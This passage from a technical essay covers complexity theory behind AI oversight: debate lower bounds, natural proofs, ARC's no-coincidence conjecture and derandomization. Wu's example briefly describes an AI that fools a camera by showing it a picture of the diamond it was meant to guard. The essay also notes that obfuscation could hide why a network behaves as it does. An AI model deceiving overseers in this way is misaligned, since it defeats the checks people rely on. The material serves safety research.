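so log₂ s ≥ log₂ n + 3 and s ≥ 8n. This is Corollary 7 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper. Each further bit in the lower bound doubles the number of gates it implies. For a million-bit input, 21 bits are provably necessary, and a proof that the judge needs 26 would imply a circuit lower bound of about 8.4 million gates.

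Two details change these figures a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare 8n with the record of about 5n, but that record is for circuits without XOR gates. Their protocol allows every two-input gate, and the record for such circuits in February 2026 was 3.1n, so the implied bound is a larger step than they claimed. However, they also assume for convenience that s is a power of 2. An address has a whole number of bits, so when n = 2²⁰, a circuit with slightly more than 4n gates already needs 23 address bits. Without the assumption, a lower bound of 26 implies only that s is greater than 4n, and a lower bound of 27 is needed to reach 8n. Even 4n would have been a record for circuits that allow every two-input gate.

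Element distinctness, an explicit problem in P, is now known to need more than 8n gates for large enough n, so a DQC bound of log₂ n + 6 would no longer imply anything new about the size of circuits for NP problems. It would still be a new result about debate, because nobody has deduced a DQC bound from the new circuit bound. A circuit lower bound does not in general imply a DQC bound. A function f can need many gates and still have a debate in which the judge reads very little, since the debate does not have to follow a circuit for f.

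Larger DQC bounds would still imply circuit lower bounds that are not yet known. If the judge had to read 1.1·log₂ n bits for some problem in NP, that problem would need at least n¹·¹/8 gates, which eventually exceeds n times any power of log n. If for every k some problem in NP required k·log₂ n + 3 bits, then circuits of size nᵏ would not be enough for all of NP, for any fixed k. But no DQC bound can show that a single problem in NP lacks polynomial-size circuits, because NP lies inside PSPACE and so each of its problems has DQC of order log n.

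### Whether natural proofs matter at this scale

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that tight DQC bounds might face the same barriers as circuit lower bounds. Razborov and Rudich's argument concerns polynomial-size circuits, though, and 8n is a very small polynomial. A natural property that excludes only circuits of size 8n would not break a pseudorandom function that needs n² gates, so whether the barrier applies here depends on how small a circuit can compute a pseudorandom function.

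Fan, Li and Yang (2022), in *The Exact Complexity of Pseudorandom Functions and the Black-Box Natural Proof Barrier*, found that the smallest circuits for pseudorandom functions on n bits have 2n + o(n) gates, provided that polynomial-size pseudorandom functions exist. The first version of their work, *The Exact Complexity of Pseudorandom Functions and Tight Barriers* (2021), also proves, with no assumption, that 2n − O(1) gates are necessary. The construction first compresses the input with a hash function, which takes 2n + o(n) gates (Chen, Li and Yang, 2022, *Extremely Efficient Constructions of Hash Functions*), and then applies an ordinary pseudorandom function to the result. If that function needs m³ gates for m bits, hashing the input down to m = n⁰·³ bits means it needs only n⁰·⁹ gates, which is negligible beside 2n.

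For large n, a pseudorandom function of this size has a DQC of at most log₂ n + 5, counting whole bits. A proof that DQC ≥ log₂ n + 6 therefore cannot rely on a property that many functions have and that can be tested in polynomial time from a few of a function's values. The test would reject all these pseudorandom functions and accept many random ones, which contradicts the security of the pseudorandom functions.

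This is weaker than the original barrier, because a natural test may read the whole truth table. Hashing a million bits down to 64, for example, gives an enormous number of inputs the same value. A test that sees all 2ⁿ entries might detect this, so the construction offers no guarantee against such a test. Existing proofs are also good evidence that one can get past 2n. Li and Yang's 3.1n bound holds for functions that do not become constant under XOR equations on the input, as long as enough freedom remains. Almost all functions have this property, but checking it means going through a vast number of sets of equations. Every later record is also above 2n, so if pseudorandom functions exist, each of those proofs must use something that a quick test cannot detect. The natural proofs barrier therefore rules out the easiest kind of argument for a DQC bound slightly above log₂ n, but leaves others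 open.

### An obstacle to proving that oversight is expensive

In the earlier example of a deterministic method that estimates how often a network outputs 1, proving that the safety method works would also prove P = BPP, which is still open. For debate, there is already an unconditional proof that the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Proving a larger lower bound on the number of bits the judge must read would settle an open question about circuits, but a developer doesn't need that proof to use debate.

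The exact number also matters little in practice. For a million-bit input and a circuit with a trillion gates, the judge must read somewhere between 21 and 43 bits, and a person can read even 43 in a few seconds. DQC leaves out larger difficulties. It doesn't count the effort needed to learn how the circuit is wired or the provers' computing time, and it assumes that Prover 1 always finds the faulty gate, which real debaters may fail to do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and questions about human values among their open problems.

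When human judgement is modelled as an oracle, researchers can prove, without any progress on circuit lower bounds, that oversight requires many consultations. Li and colleagues, for example, proved a lower bound of about 820 consultations for five levels of delicate sub-claims. In their setting, the judge and the honest critic can learn about human judgement only by asking, so the proof only has to count questions. In the DQC setting, f is an explicit function and the judge may exploit any pattern in it, so a proof has to rule out every possible shortcut, which is also why circuit lower bounds are hard to prove.

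## NP versus coNP and whether every surprising network has a short explanation

A debate judge can check an AI's answer without knowing how the AI computed it. Other researchers want guarantees about the network itself, such as "no input makes this network produce a harmful output". Such claims belong to coNP, and if NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, some true ones have no short proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, conjectures that something weaker than a proof is available whenever the claim would otherwise be true only by an extraordinary coincidence. Refuting this conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP.

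### Gowers's principle and ARC's plan

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians believe some statements they cannot prove, such as that all ten digits appear equally often in π. He proposed a no-coincidence principle, which says that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there would have to be a reason, and nobody sees any sign of one.

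The reason can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. Among the first n primes, those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 almost always outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, estimates that a random process would produce such a persistent lead over the first 10,000 primes or so only about 1% of the time. Mathematicians have a heuristic argument for the bias, but the proofs Wu knew of all assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. A fact that would often occur by chance needs no reason. For example, the first 100,000 digits of π contain more odd digits than even ones, which would happen about half the time with random digits.

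ARC applies the principle to trained neural networks. A trained network performs far better than one with random weights, so there should be an explanation in its structure. ARC wants to use this explanation in calculations, so people don't need to be able to understand it. One use would be to estimate the probability of a harmful output too rare to appear in tests. Another would be to detect when a network gets a familiar result for an unfamiliar reason. In Wu's example, an AI guards a diamond, and a camera shows whether the diamond is still there. If the AI puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the camera still shows a diamond, but the explanation that held during training no longer applies.

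Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, describes two bets behind this plan in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks the first, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. The no-coincidence conjecture is a precise statement of part of the first bet.

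### The conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) concerns reversible circuits. Each gate in such a circuit maps three bits to three bits in a way that can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. For a reversible circuit C on 3n bits, P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

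- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates each. The wires are connected at random, and each gate is one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

For n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is

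(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

For general n, the chance is about e to the power −2ⁿ.

A chance of 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ is not small enough to rule out luck when n = 10, because the circuits have 1,000 gates and the choice of gates alone gives about 10⁴⁶⁰⁵ circuits. But as n increases, the chance shrinks much faster than the number of circuits grows. For n = 20, the chance is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ and there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits, so we would not expect any circuit of that size to have property P by luck.

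Some circuits do have property P. ARC's example applies a NOT gate to every bit, so any input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n ones. The reason is obvious here, and π can contain it. The conjecture implies that V can recognize every circuit with property P from a short string, however complicated the circuit is.

V may wrongly accept some circuits. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. For n = 10, only 1,024 settings of the scrambled bits end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of violating P. About 37% of these circuits therefore have property P by chance. V must accept that 37%, but it may also accept the other 63%, because circuits that leave a third of their bits unchanged are extremely rare among random circuits.

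### Two versions that ARC dropped

ARC first considered ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the property that the output is always 1. This version had two problems. First, under many natural ways of drawing random circuits, most deep circuits compute a constant function, so an output that is always 1 is not surprising. Second, V would not need advice. It could run the circuit on ten random inputs and accept if every output was 1, which would happen for a random function with probability 1 in 1,024.

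The next version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property that the output is never all zeros. A few test runs no longer help, because even a typical random function outputs all zeros only once in 2ⁿ inputs, or about once in 10³⁰ for n = 100. But these random circuits also tend to become constant. Reversible circuits cannot be constant, because different inputs give different outputs. ARC is not committed to the reversible version either, and would revise it if someone found a trivial verifier.

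### Why deciding P(C) is coNP-hard

Take any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit. ARC divides 3n bits into three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and defines a reversible circuit C′ as follows:

- if D(x) = 1, C′ leaves all the bits unchanged;
- if D(x) = 0, C′ flips every bit of z.

Applying C′ twice restores the input, so C′ is reversible. P(C′) concerns only the inputs where z is all zeros. If D(x) = 1 for some x, then C′ leaves (x, y, 00…0) unchanged, so the output ends in n zeros and P(C′) is false. If D(x) = 0 for every x, then C′ always turns the zeros in z into ones, so P(C′) is true. For example, if D computes x₁ AND x₂, the input 11 makes D output 1, so P(C′) is false.

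So P(C′) is true exactly when D is unsatisfiable. ARC mistakenly writes "satisfiable" in its footnote, which would make the problem NP-hard. The construction shows that the problem is coNP-hard, as ARC states in the main text.

The footnote also does not explain how to build C′ from three-bit gates, which requires space for the intermediate values of D. The block z can provide this space because it is all zeros on every input that matters for P. One first adds unused inputs to D until n exceeds the number of gates in D. The new circuit writes the value of each gate into a separate bit of z, flips the last bit of z if the final value is 0, and then undoes the other writes in reverse order. This circuit behaves differently from C′ when z does not start as all zeros, but P does not depend on those inputs.

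Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, studies the related problem of whether two reversible circuits agree for every setting of all their bits, including the workspace. This problem lacks that feature, so his proof needs a more powerful tool, Barrington's theorem.

Property P is also in coNP, because an input that violates it is a short disproof. It is therefore coNP-complete, meaning that every problem in coNP translates into a question about whether some reversible circuit has the property.

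### What follows at 100% and at 99%

Suppose V had to reject every circuit without property P, whatever the advice. Any π that V accepted would then be a short proof of P(C), so P would be in NP. Since P is coNP-complete, NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then P has short proofs and such a verifier exists. The error-free version of the conjecture is therefore equivalent to NP = coNP.

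With 99%, only the second half of this argument works. If NP = coNP, there is a verifier that accepts exactly the circuits with property P, so it rejects at least 99% of random circuits if at most 1% have the property. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, credit the 1% bound to Gay and colleagues, who proved that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent. Independence between pairs of outputs is enough, because the number of inputs that violate P then has mean 2ⁿ and variance at most 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this number is zero is at most 1/2ⁿ, or about 0.1% for n = 10.

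If the conjecture is false, then NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP. A verifier with a PSPACE-complete oracle can decide P(C) with a single query and no advice, so the conjecture is true relative to that oracle, and no relativizing argument can refute it. The lack of a refutation so far is therefore only weak evidence for the conjecture. A proof of the conjecture is not known to settle NP versus coNP. ARC's researchers expect that the conjecture is true and that NP ≠ coNP.

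Wu compares the conjecture with a hypothesis of Uriel Feige's to show that the advice string is essential. A random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 600 conditions is satisfiable with probability at most about 1 in 50,000. Feige conjectured that no efficient algorithm can confirm that most such formulas are unsatisfiable without ever being wrong. The satisfiable formulas are the rare, surprising ones, so the problem would be trivial if a verifier could receive advice, because the advice could be a satisfying assignment. For ARC's property, the surprising circuits are those for which no violating input exists, and there is no obvious string to supply as advice.

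### What a refutation from cryptography would need

Someone might still refute the conjecture by assuming NP ≠ coNP or something stronger. A natural idea is to build circuits with property P and disguise them as random ones. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that no efficient test can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues have proposed a way to obfuscate by making many small random changes to a reversible circuit. Their construction assumes that long random reversible circuits look random even to someone who knows what function they compute.

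Wu uses obfuscation to argue against verifiers that work without advice. A designer could make a circuit satisfy P by adding a special step for inputs that end in zeros. That step might leave a visible trace, but obfuscation would remove any trace that is not inherent in the function. It would then be very hard for an efficient test to distinguish the circuit from a random one.

Advice lets V identify an obfuscated circuit, because the string π can contain the original circuit and the obfuscator's coin flips. V then repeats the obfuscation and checks that the result is C. More generally, suppose an efficient procedure provably produces only circuits with property P. The advice for any of these circuits can consist of the procedure, the proof that it works and the coin flips. A counterexample to the conjecture would have to consist of circuits that nobody can produce in this way.

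The existence of obfuscation also does not by itself imply that any problem is computationally hard. Canetti (2025) points out that obfuscation would exist even if P = NP, in which case the conjecture would be true.

Cryptographers have also studied generators that are secure against tests with advice. *Failure of the strong feasible disjunction property* (2026) relies on the demi-bit conjecture, which states that some generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string so that any small test with advice that accepts a noticeable share of all strings must also accept some of the generator's outputs. This rules out short certificates that a string did not come from the generator. V needs the opposite kind of certificate, which shows that a circuit is special, and no generator can rule those out because the seed can serve as the advice.

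One way to argue against the conjecture would be to find a procedure R that translates formulas into reversible circuits. R would have to turn every unsatisfiable formula into a circuit with property P, and turn satisfiable formulas drawn from some distribution into circuits spread almost evenly over all random reversible circuits. If V existed, running R and then V would accept every unsatisfiable formula, given suitable advice, and reject about 99% of the satisfiable formulas drawn from that distribution. The assumption that no verifier can do this is an average-case strengthening of NP ≠ coNP, and if it holds, the conjecture would be false.

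R's circuits would have to make up a large share of all circuits. If they only looked random to efficient tests, V could still use advice to recognize them. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) shows one reason this is difficult. It proves that a random reversible circuit with L gates on n bits almost never has an equivalent with fewer than about L/(n³ log n) gates, for L up to about 2ⁿ. A procedure that disguises a small circuit as a vastly larger one can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the large circuits.

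Even if the conjecture is true, ARC would still have to find the explanations. Wu thinks obfuscation makes it unlikely that they can always be found from the finished network alone, but a developer also has the complete record of training. If training used a secret key to insert a hidden rule, the record would contain the step that generated the key. Wu suggests building the explanation during training, starting with an empty one for the random initial network and updating it each time the weights change. The explanation would only have to cover structure that the network uses, so it could ignore parts that training never meaningfully changed.

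### Why the conjecture may be true but unprovable

ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can be neither proved nor refuted from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A proof would have to show that no circuit of any size has property P purely by chance. The estimate for n = 20 implies that such a circuit is extremely unlikely, but it treats circuits as random permutations, and a specific circuit is not random.

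For a specific verifier with a specific limit on the length of the advice, a computer could in principle confirm any failure on a circuit by trying every input and every advice string. It could also confirm that the verifier accepted too many random circuits of some size. So if ZFC could neither prove nor refute that the verifier works, the verifier would in fact work. ARC thinks it is realistic to find a verifier that probably meets the conditions, even if nobody can ever prove that it does. A developer who used one would be relying on strong heuristic evidence.

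### The version for neural networks

ARC used reversible circuits partly because random neural networks are hard to analyse. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson describes a version for neural networks that take 2n bits and output n real numbers. An output with only negative entries represents catastrophic behaviour. The task is to distinguish a network with random weights from one whose output has at least one positive entry for every input. A catastrophic input is a short proof that a network lacks this property. Christiano conjectures that every network with this property has a short string that distinguishes it from at least 99% of random networks.

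The question makes sense only if random networks behave somewhat like random functions. Whether they do depends on the activation function, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that in very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero when its input is normally distributed. The function tanh meets this condition. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, meets it only after its mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, is subtracted.

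Their formula shows how this happens layer by layer. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, ReLU raises it to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three layers. The correlation approaches 1 with depth, so a deep ReLU network treats all inputs almost alike. With the shifted ReLU, the correlation instead falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 and approaches 0. The theorem relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width. It also establishes weaker independence than Gay and colleagues found for reversible circuits, where the remaining dependence is exponentially small.

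The formal conjecture in Dunbar and Aaronson's paper uses n input bits instead of 2n, which appears to be a mistake. With n bits there are 2ⁿ inputs, each with a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of giving an all-negative output, so the expected number of such inputs is about one. If the outputs are close enough to independent, about 37% of random networks have none. A verifier that accepts all of these networks cannot also reject 99% of random networks. With 2n input bits, as in Aaronson's talk, the expected number is 2ⁿ, which avoids this problem.

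Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the network version is true, though Aaronson said in his talk that he was sceptical. He suspects that when a network has the surprising property, it may typically be "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Dunbar and Aaronson argue that a working verifier would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and that a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, including inside AI models. The second inference is weaker. V must accept every circuit with property P, so a few exceptional circuits at each of infinitely many sizes would defeat it, and training might never produce circuits like them.

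The available experiments cover only small cases. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, reported that when ARC randomly generated small reversible circuits with property P, it was obvious from looking at them why the property held. He noted that this doesn't settle what happens as circuits grow.

### Can the 99% be pushed towards 100%?

If a verifier that is right about 99% of random circuits could always be improved efficiently, the computational no-coincidence conjecture might be equivalent to NP = coNP. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (De Bona, 2025) shows how to improve such a verifier under an extra assumption.

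A circuit is a false positive if it lacks property P but V accepts it with some advice. Recognizing false positives is an NP problem, because that advice and an input that violates P together form a witness. Recognizing circuits that lack P is NP-complete, so there is an efficient translation f such that a circuit C is a false positive exactly when f(C) lacks P. De Bona's new verifier takes advice on both C and f(C), and accepts only if V accepts both.

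If a circuit C has property P, it is not a false positive, so f(C) also has property P, and suitable advice exists for both. A false positive passes only if V is also wrong about f(C). De Bona assumes that, for some fixed δ > 0, one can choose f so that V catches at least a fraction δ of the false positives, and that one can do this in every round. After m rounds, the share of false positives is at most 1% × (1 − δ)ᵐ. With δ = 1/2, 14 rounds reduce it from 1% to less than one in a million.

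The verifier's running time can grow very quickly, because each round translates the previous round's output. If every translation squares the length of its input, 14 rounds multiply the exponent in the running time by 2¹⁴ = 16,384. The running time is still polynomial for any fixed error rate, but De Bona's bound grows exponentially as the error rate approaches zero. The argument therefore does not produce an error-free verifier or show that the conjecture implies NP = coNP.

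Hilton replied that the amplified version seemed plausible to him, and that an unconditional proof of the amplification would not make him much less confident in the conjecture. De Bona had also considered a stronger assumption, under which the running time would grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the error rate. According to another reply from ARC, this assumption would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so ε could be made smaller than the share of a single circuit while the running time stayed polynomial, and the verifier would then make no errors. The reply added that an easy proof of this equivalence was unlikely.

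The conjecture remains open. De Bona leans towards thinking it is false, but expects it to be hard to refute because a refutation would prove NP ≠ coNP.

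## Derandomization: why removing randomness is tied to circuit lower bounds

Many safety questions are about how often a network does something. In the general problem, called circuit acceptance estimation, we are given a circuit with n input bits and must estimate, to within a stated margin, the fraction of its 2ⁿ inputs on which it outputs 1. Random sampling makes this easy. Running the circuit on 10,000 random inputs gives an answer within 1 percentage point about 95% of the time, and with 73,000 runs the chance of a larger error is below one in a million. The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the circuit. Nobody knows a deterministic polynomial-time method that works for every circuit.

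An efficient deterministic algorithm for estimating, to within 0.1, the fraction of random choices on which a program accepts would prove P = BPP and slightly more. A BPP algorithm must clearly favour one answer on every input, but a useful program may accept some inputs half the time. The class promise-BPP covers such programs by allowing any answer on those inputs. Impagliazzo's *Hardness as Randomness* explains that derandomizing promise-BPP is at least as strong as proving P = BPP and seems stronger. Derandomizing promise-BPP is equivalent to estimating the acceptance fraction deterministically, since an algorithm can find the fraction by testing whether it lies above or below a series of thresholds.

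### A fixed list of inputs, and what advice changes

One list of inputs can replace the coin flips for all circuits of a given size. For example, suppose each circuit has 1,000 gates and at most 1,000 input bits. Each gate has one of 16 types and reads from two of at most 2,000 places, so there are fewer than 10⁷⁸⁰⁷ such circuits. If someone draws 900,000 inputs at random, the fraction that a particular circuit accepts will differ from the fraction it accepts over all inputs by more than 0.1 with probability at most about 10⁻⁷⁸¹⁷. The chance of an error that large for any of the circuits is therefore below one in a billion. Almost every list of this length works, but nobody knows a fast deterministic procedure that provably produces one.

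Leonard Adleman used a similar argument in 1978 to show that BPP lies inside P/poly. Suppose an algorithm errs with probability at most 1/3 on every 20-bit input. Taking the majority answer of 263 runs reduces the error to less than 1 in 2²¹. There are 2²⁰ inputs, so a random sequence of coin flips gives the wrong answer on fewer than 0.5 of them on average. So more than half of all sequences are right on every input, and any of these can serve as the advice for inputs of length 20.

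Coin flips are therefore unnecessary for every BPP problem if the algorithm receives advice for each input length, and this is proved unconditionally. P = BPP means that each of these problems has a single deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that needs no advice. If the advice may depend on the individual circuit, estimation is trivial, because the advice can be the answer. It is no longer trivial if the algorithm must check that the advice is right.

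### From a hard function to a list of inputs

A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that small circuits cannot distinguish from a random one. Its outputs for all possible seeds form a list of the kind just described. Unlike a cryptographic generator, which must run faster than the tests it defeats, a generator for derandomization may run slower, so it can be built from any sufficiently hard function f.

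Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson published the main construction in 1994. It applies f to many overlapping groups of seed bits. For example, 25 seed bits can be arranged in a 5 × 5 grid. There are 125 polynomials of degree at most 2 with arithmetic modulo 5, and the graph of each one selects five bits, one from each column. The graphs of two different polynomials share at most two positions. Applying f to each group turns 25 bits into 125. Real uses need much larger groups, since no function of five bits is hard.

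The proof turns any successful test into a circuit for f:

1. Suppose a small circuit can tell the generator's outputs from random strings. Then a slightly larger circuit can predict one of the output bits from the earlier ones, with a probability slightly above 1/2.
2. Fix the 20 seed bits outside that bit's group to the values that help the predictor most. Each earlier output bit now depends on at most two free bits, so a table with four entries gives its value.
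3. The tables and the predictor together form a small circuit that guesses f from the five free bits more often than chance.

This rules out a successful test only if f is hard on average, meaning that small circuits cannot predict it even slightly better than chance. Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed in *P = BPP if E requires exponential circuits* (1997) that worst-case hardness is enough. Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan state the theorem as follows in *Pseudorandom generators without the XOR Lemma* (2000): if some decision problem in E, the class of problems solvable in time 2^O(n), has circuit complexity 2^Ω(n) for all but finitely many n, then P = BPP.

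Two steps turn worst-case hardness into average-case hardness. The first replaces f with a low-degree extension, say of degree 20. Suppose a circuit computes the extension correctly at 99% of points. To find its value at any point v, one can pick a random line through v, run the circuit at 21 other points on the line, and fit a polynomial to the results. Each of the 21 points is uniformly random on its own, so each answer is wrong with probability at most 1%, and all 21 are right with probability at least 79%. So if f is hard in the worst case, every small circuit gets the extension wrong at more than 1% of points.

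The second step takes the XOR of several values. If a circuit can compute a single value correctly on only 90% of inputs, its advantage over guessing the XOR shrinks with each added value. With 20 independent values, it is right about 50.6% of the time. But independent inputs require such a long seed that trying every seed would take more than polynomial time. Impagliazzo and Wigderson shortened the seed by choosing the inputs with a random walk on a well-connected graph, combined with Nisan and Wigderson's overlapping groups.

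For circuits with t gates, the seed then has about c·log₂ t bits for some constant c, so there are about tᶜ seeds to try. This number is polynomial in t, but with c = 3 and a million gates, trying every seed would take 10¹⁸ runs, while sampling takes 10,000.

Weaker hardness assumptions give slower derandomization. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues showed in *BPP Has Subexponential Time Simulations Unless EXPTIME Has Publishable Proofs* that if EXP lacks polynomial-size circuits, deterministic algorithms can solve every BPP problem in subexponential time at infinitely many input lengths.

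### Why most researchers expect P = BPP

If P ≠ BPP, then for every problem in E and every ε > 0, circuits with fewer than 2^(εn) gates solve the problem at infinitely many input lengths. Such circuits would exist even for simulating an arbitrary program for 2ⁿ steps. Impagliazzo considers this implication strong evidence for P = BPP, because P ≠ BPP would require small circuits for all of these hard problems at once.

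The argument relies on a belief about exponential hardness. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed that such beliefs can be wrong, but it has little bearing on this one. Impagliazzo and Wigderson's theorem needs only one hard problem anywhere in E, and Computational Complexity notes that OpenAI's algorithm speeds up k-SAT but gives nothing new for other NP problems such as Subset Sum.

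Researchers have also removed randomness in many individual cases. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a deterministic polynomial-time test for prime numbers. Until November 2026, the only known linear-time algorithms for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the least total weight that connects a whole network, were randomized. Aaronson describes a deterministic linear-time algorithm by Khanna, Putterman and Song.

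In October 2026 OpenAI proved L = RL = BPL, which means that coin flips do not let algorithms with logarithmic memory solve any more problems. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports that a proof in Lean followed. An algorithm with so little memory cannot store most of its coin flips, so a substitute for them only has to pass tests that use equally little memory. The substitute has to pass harder tests when the algorithm runs in polynomial time, because such an algorithm can store all of its coin flips and search them for any pattern.

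### Why a derandomization would prove a circuit lower bound

A good list of inputs gives a hard function. Suppose a fast algorithm produces a list of a million strings that estimates the acceptance probability of every t-gate circuit to within 0.1. Let g be the function on 21 bits that outputs 1 if some string on the list begins with those bits. It outputs 1 for every string on the list but for fewer than half of all strings, because at most a million of the 2,097,152 possible beginnings occur on the list. The list's estimate for any circuit that computes g is therefore off by more than 0.1, so g needs more than t gates. In general, a list of polynomial length gives a problem in E that needs exponential-size circuits.

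Together with Impagliazzo and Wigderson's theorem, this implies that a generator can derandomize promise-BPP in polynomial time exactly when E requires exponential-size circuits (van Melkebeek and Mocelin Sdroievski, 2023, *Instance-Wise Hardness versus Randomness Tradeoffs for Arthur-Merlin Protocols*).

A deterministic method could study the gates of each circuit instead of using a fixed list. *In search of an easy witness* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson, 2002) shows that such a method would still imply a lower bound. The paper proves that if NEXP is contained in P/poly, then NEXP equals MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short witness that a polynomial-time verifier can check using coin flips.

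If a deterministic estimator exists, it can replace the verifier's coin flips, so MA = NP. If NEXP also had polynomial-size circuits, it would equal MA and therefore NP, which contradicts the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem. The estimator's existence therefore implies that NEXP is not contained in P/poly, which no one has proved.

The proof assumes that NEXP has small circuits and shows that small circuits can then describe exponentially long witnesses for NEXP problems. Suppose instead that some "yes" instances have only witnesses that no small circuit describes. A nondeterministic machine could guess such a witness, check it, and use it as the hard function in a generator. This would derandomize enough problems to contradict the assumption. So witnesses with small circuits must exist, and an exponential-time machine can find them by trying every small circuit. That makes NEXP equal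 to EXP, and researchers already knew that EXP = MA if EXP has polynomial-size circuits.

The same lower bound follows even if the estimator needs a short piece of advice for each circuit, because an NP machine can guess the advice along with the witness. This holds as long as the estimator never accepts advice that leads to a wrong estimate.

### Polynomial identity testing

P = BPP alone is not enough for this argument, because an MA verifier may accept a badly chosen witness about half the time, and P = BPP does not cover such undecided cases. *Derandomizing Polynomial Identity Tests means proving circuit lower bounds* (Kabanets and Impagliazzo, 2004) instead uses a BPP problem in which every instance has a definite answer.

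Polynomial identity testing is the problem of deciding whether an arithmetic circuit, made of additions and multiplications, computes the zero polynomial. Multiplying everything out can take too long. For example, (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)···(x₁₀₀ + y₁₀₀) expands to 2¹⁰⁰ terms. The usual test instead evaluates the circuit at one random point. If each coordinate comes from a set of a million numbers, then by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma the test misses a nonzero polynomial of degree 100 with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

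Kabanets and Impagliazzo proved that if a deterministic algorithm can test polynomial identities over the integers in polynomial time, at least one of two lower bounds holds: NEXP is not contained in P/poly, or the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits. The permanent of a matrix is its determinant without the minus signs, so the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has permanent ad + bc. The same conclusion follows even if the algorithm is nondeterministic, takes subexponential time, and works at infinitely many input lengths rather than all of them.

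To prove the polynomial-time version, suppose there is a fast deterministic test but both lower bounds fail.

1. NEXP has polynomial-size circuits, so NEXP = MA by the theorem of Impagliazzo and colleagues.
2. Results of Leslie Valiant and Seinosuke Toda imply that a polynomial-time machine that can compute permanents can solve every problem in MA.
3. An NP machine guesses small arithmetic circuits p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the permanents of matrices of each size up to n. It checks that p₁(x) = x and that each later circuit agrees with the expansion along the first row. For 2 × 2 matrices, this means p₂(a, b, c, d) = a·p₁(d) + b·p₁(c). These are polynomial identities, so the deterministic test can confirm them.
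4. The machine can now compute every permanent it needs, so it solves any problem in NEXP in polynomial time. This contradicts the time hierarchy theorem.

Anthropic proved one of the two lower bounds in November 2026. Its proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs arithmetic circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), which grows faster than any polynomial, as Computational Complexity explains. A proof of P = BPP would therefore no longer give a new circuit lower bound through Kabanets and Impagliazzo's theorem.

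The result on the permanent also helps with derandomization. Kabanets and Impagliazzo proved a partial converse, that if the permanent needs superpolynomial arithmetic circuits, then a deterministic algorithm can test identities in subexponential time for arithmetic formulas, which are circuits that use each intermediate result only once. This conclusion now holds without any assumption.

P = BPP would still settle other open questions. The time hierarchy theorem gives P ≠ EXP, so P = BPP would imply BPP ≠ EXP, which nobody has proved. Nobody has even separated BPP from EXPᴺᴾ, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with an oracle for 3-SAT. *On the Complexity of Avoiding Heavy Elements* (Lu, Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) calls this embarrassing, given how many researchers believe P = BPP. A deterministic estimator for all circuits would still prove that NEXP is not contained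 in P/poly, because that argument does not involve the permanent.

### Slightly faster than exhaustive search

Williams showed in 2010 that a far slower estimator would be enough to imply a circuit lower bound. Suppose a deterministic algorithm can take any circuit with n inputs and polynomially many gates and estimate the fraction of inputs it accepts to within 0.1, in time 2ⁿ/s(n), where s(n) grows faster than every polynomial. Then NEXP is not contained in P/poly. An algorithm that takes 2^(0.999n) steps would qualify, although for n = 100 it would save only 7% of the work of trying every input.

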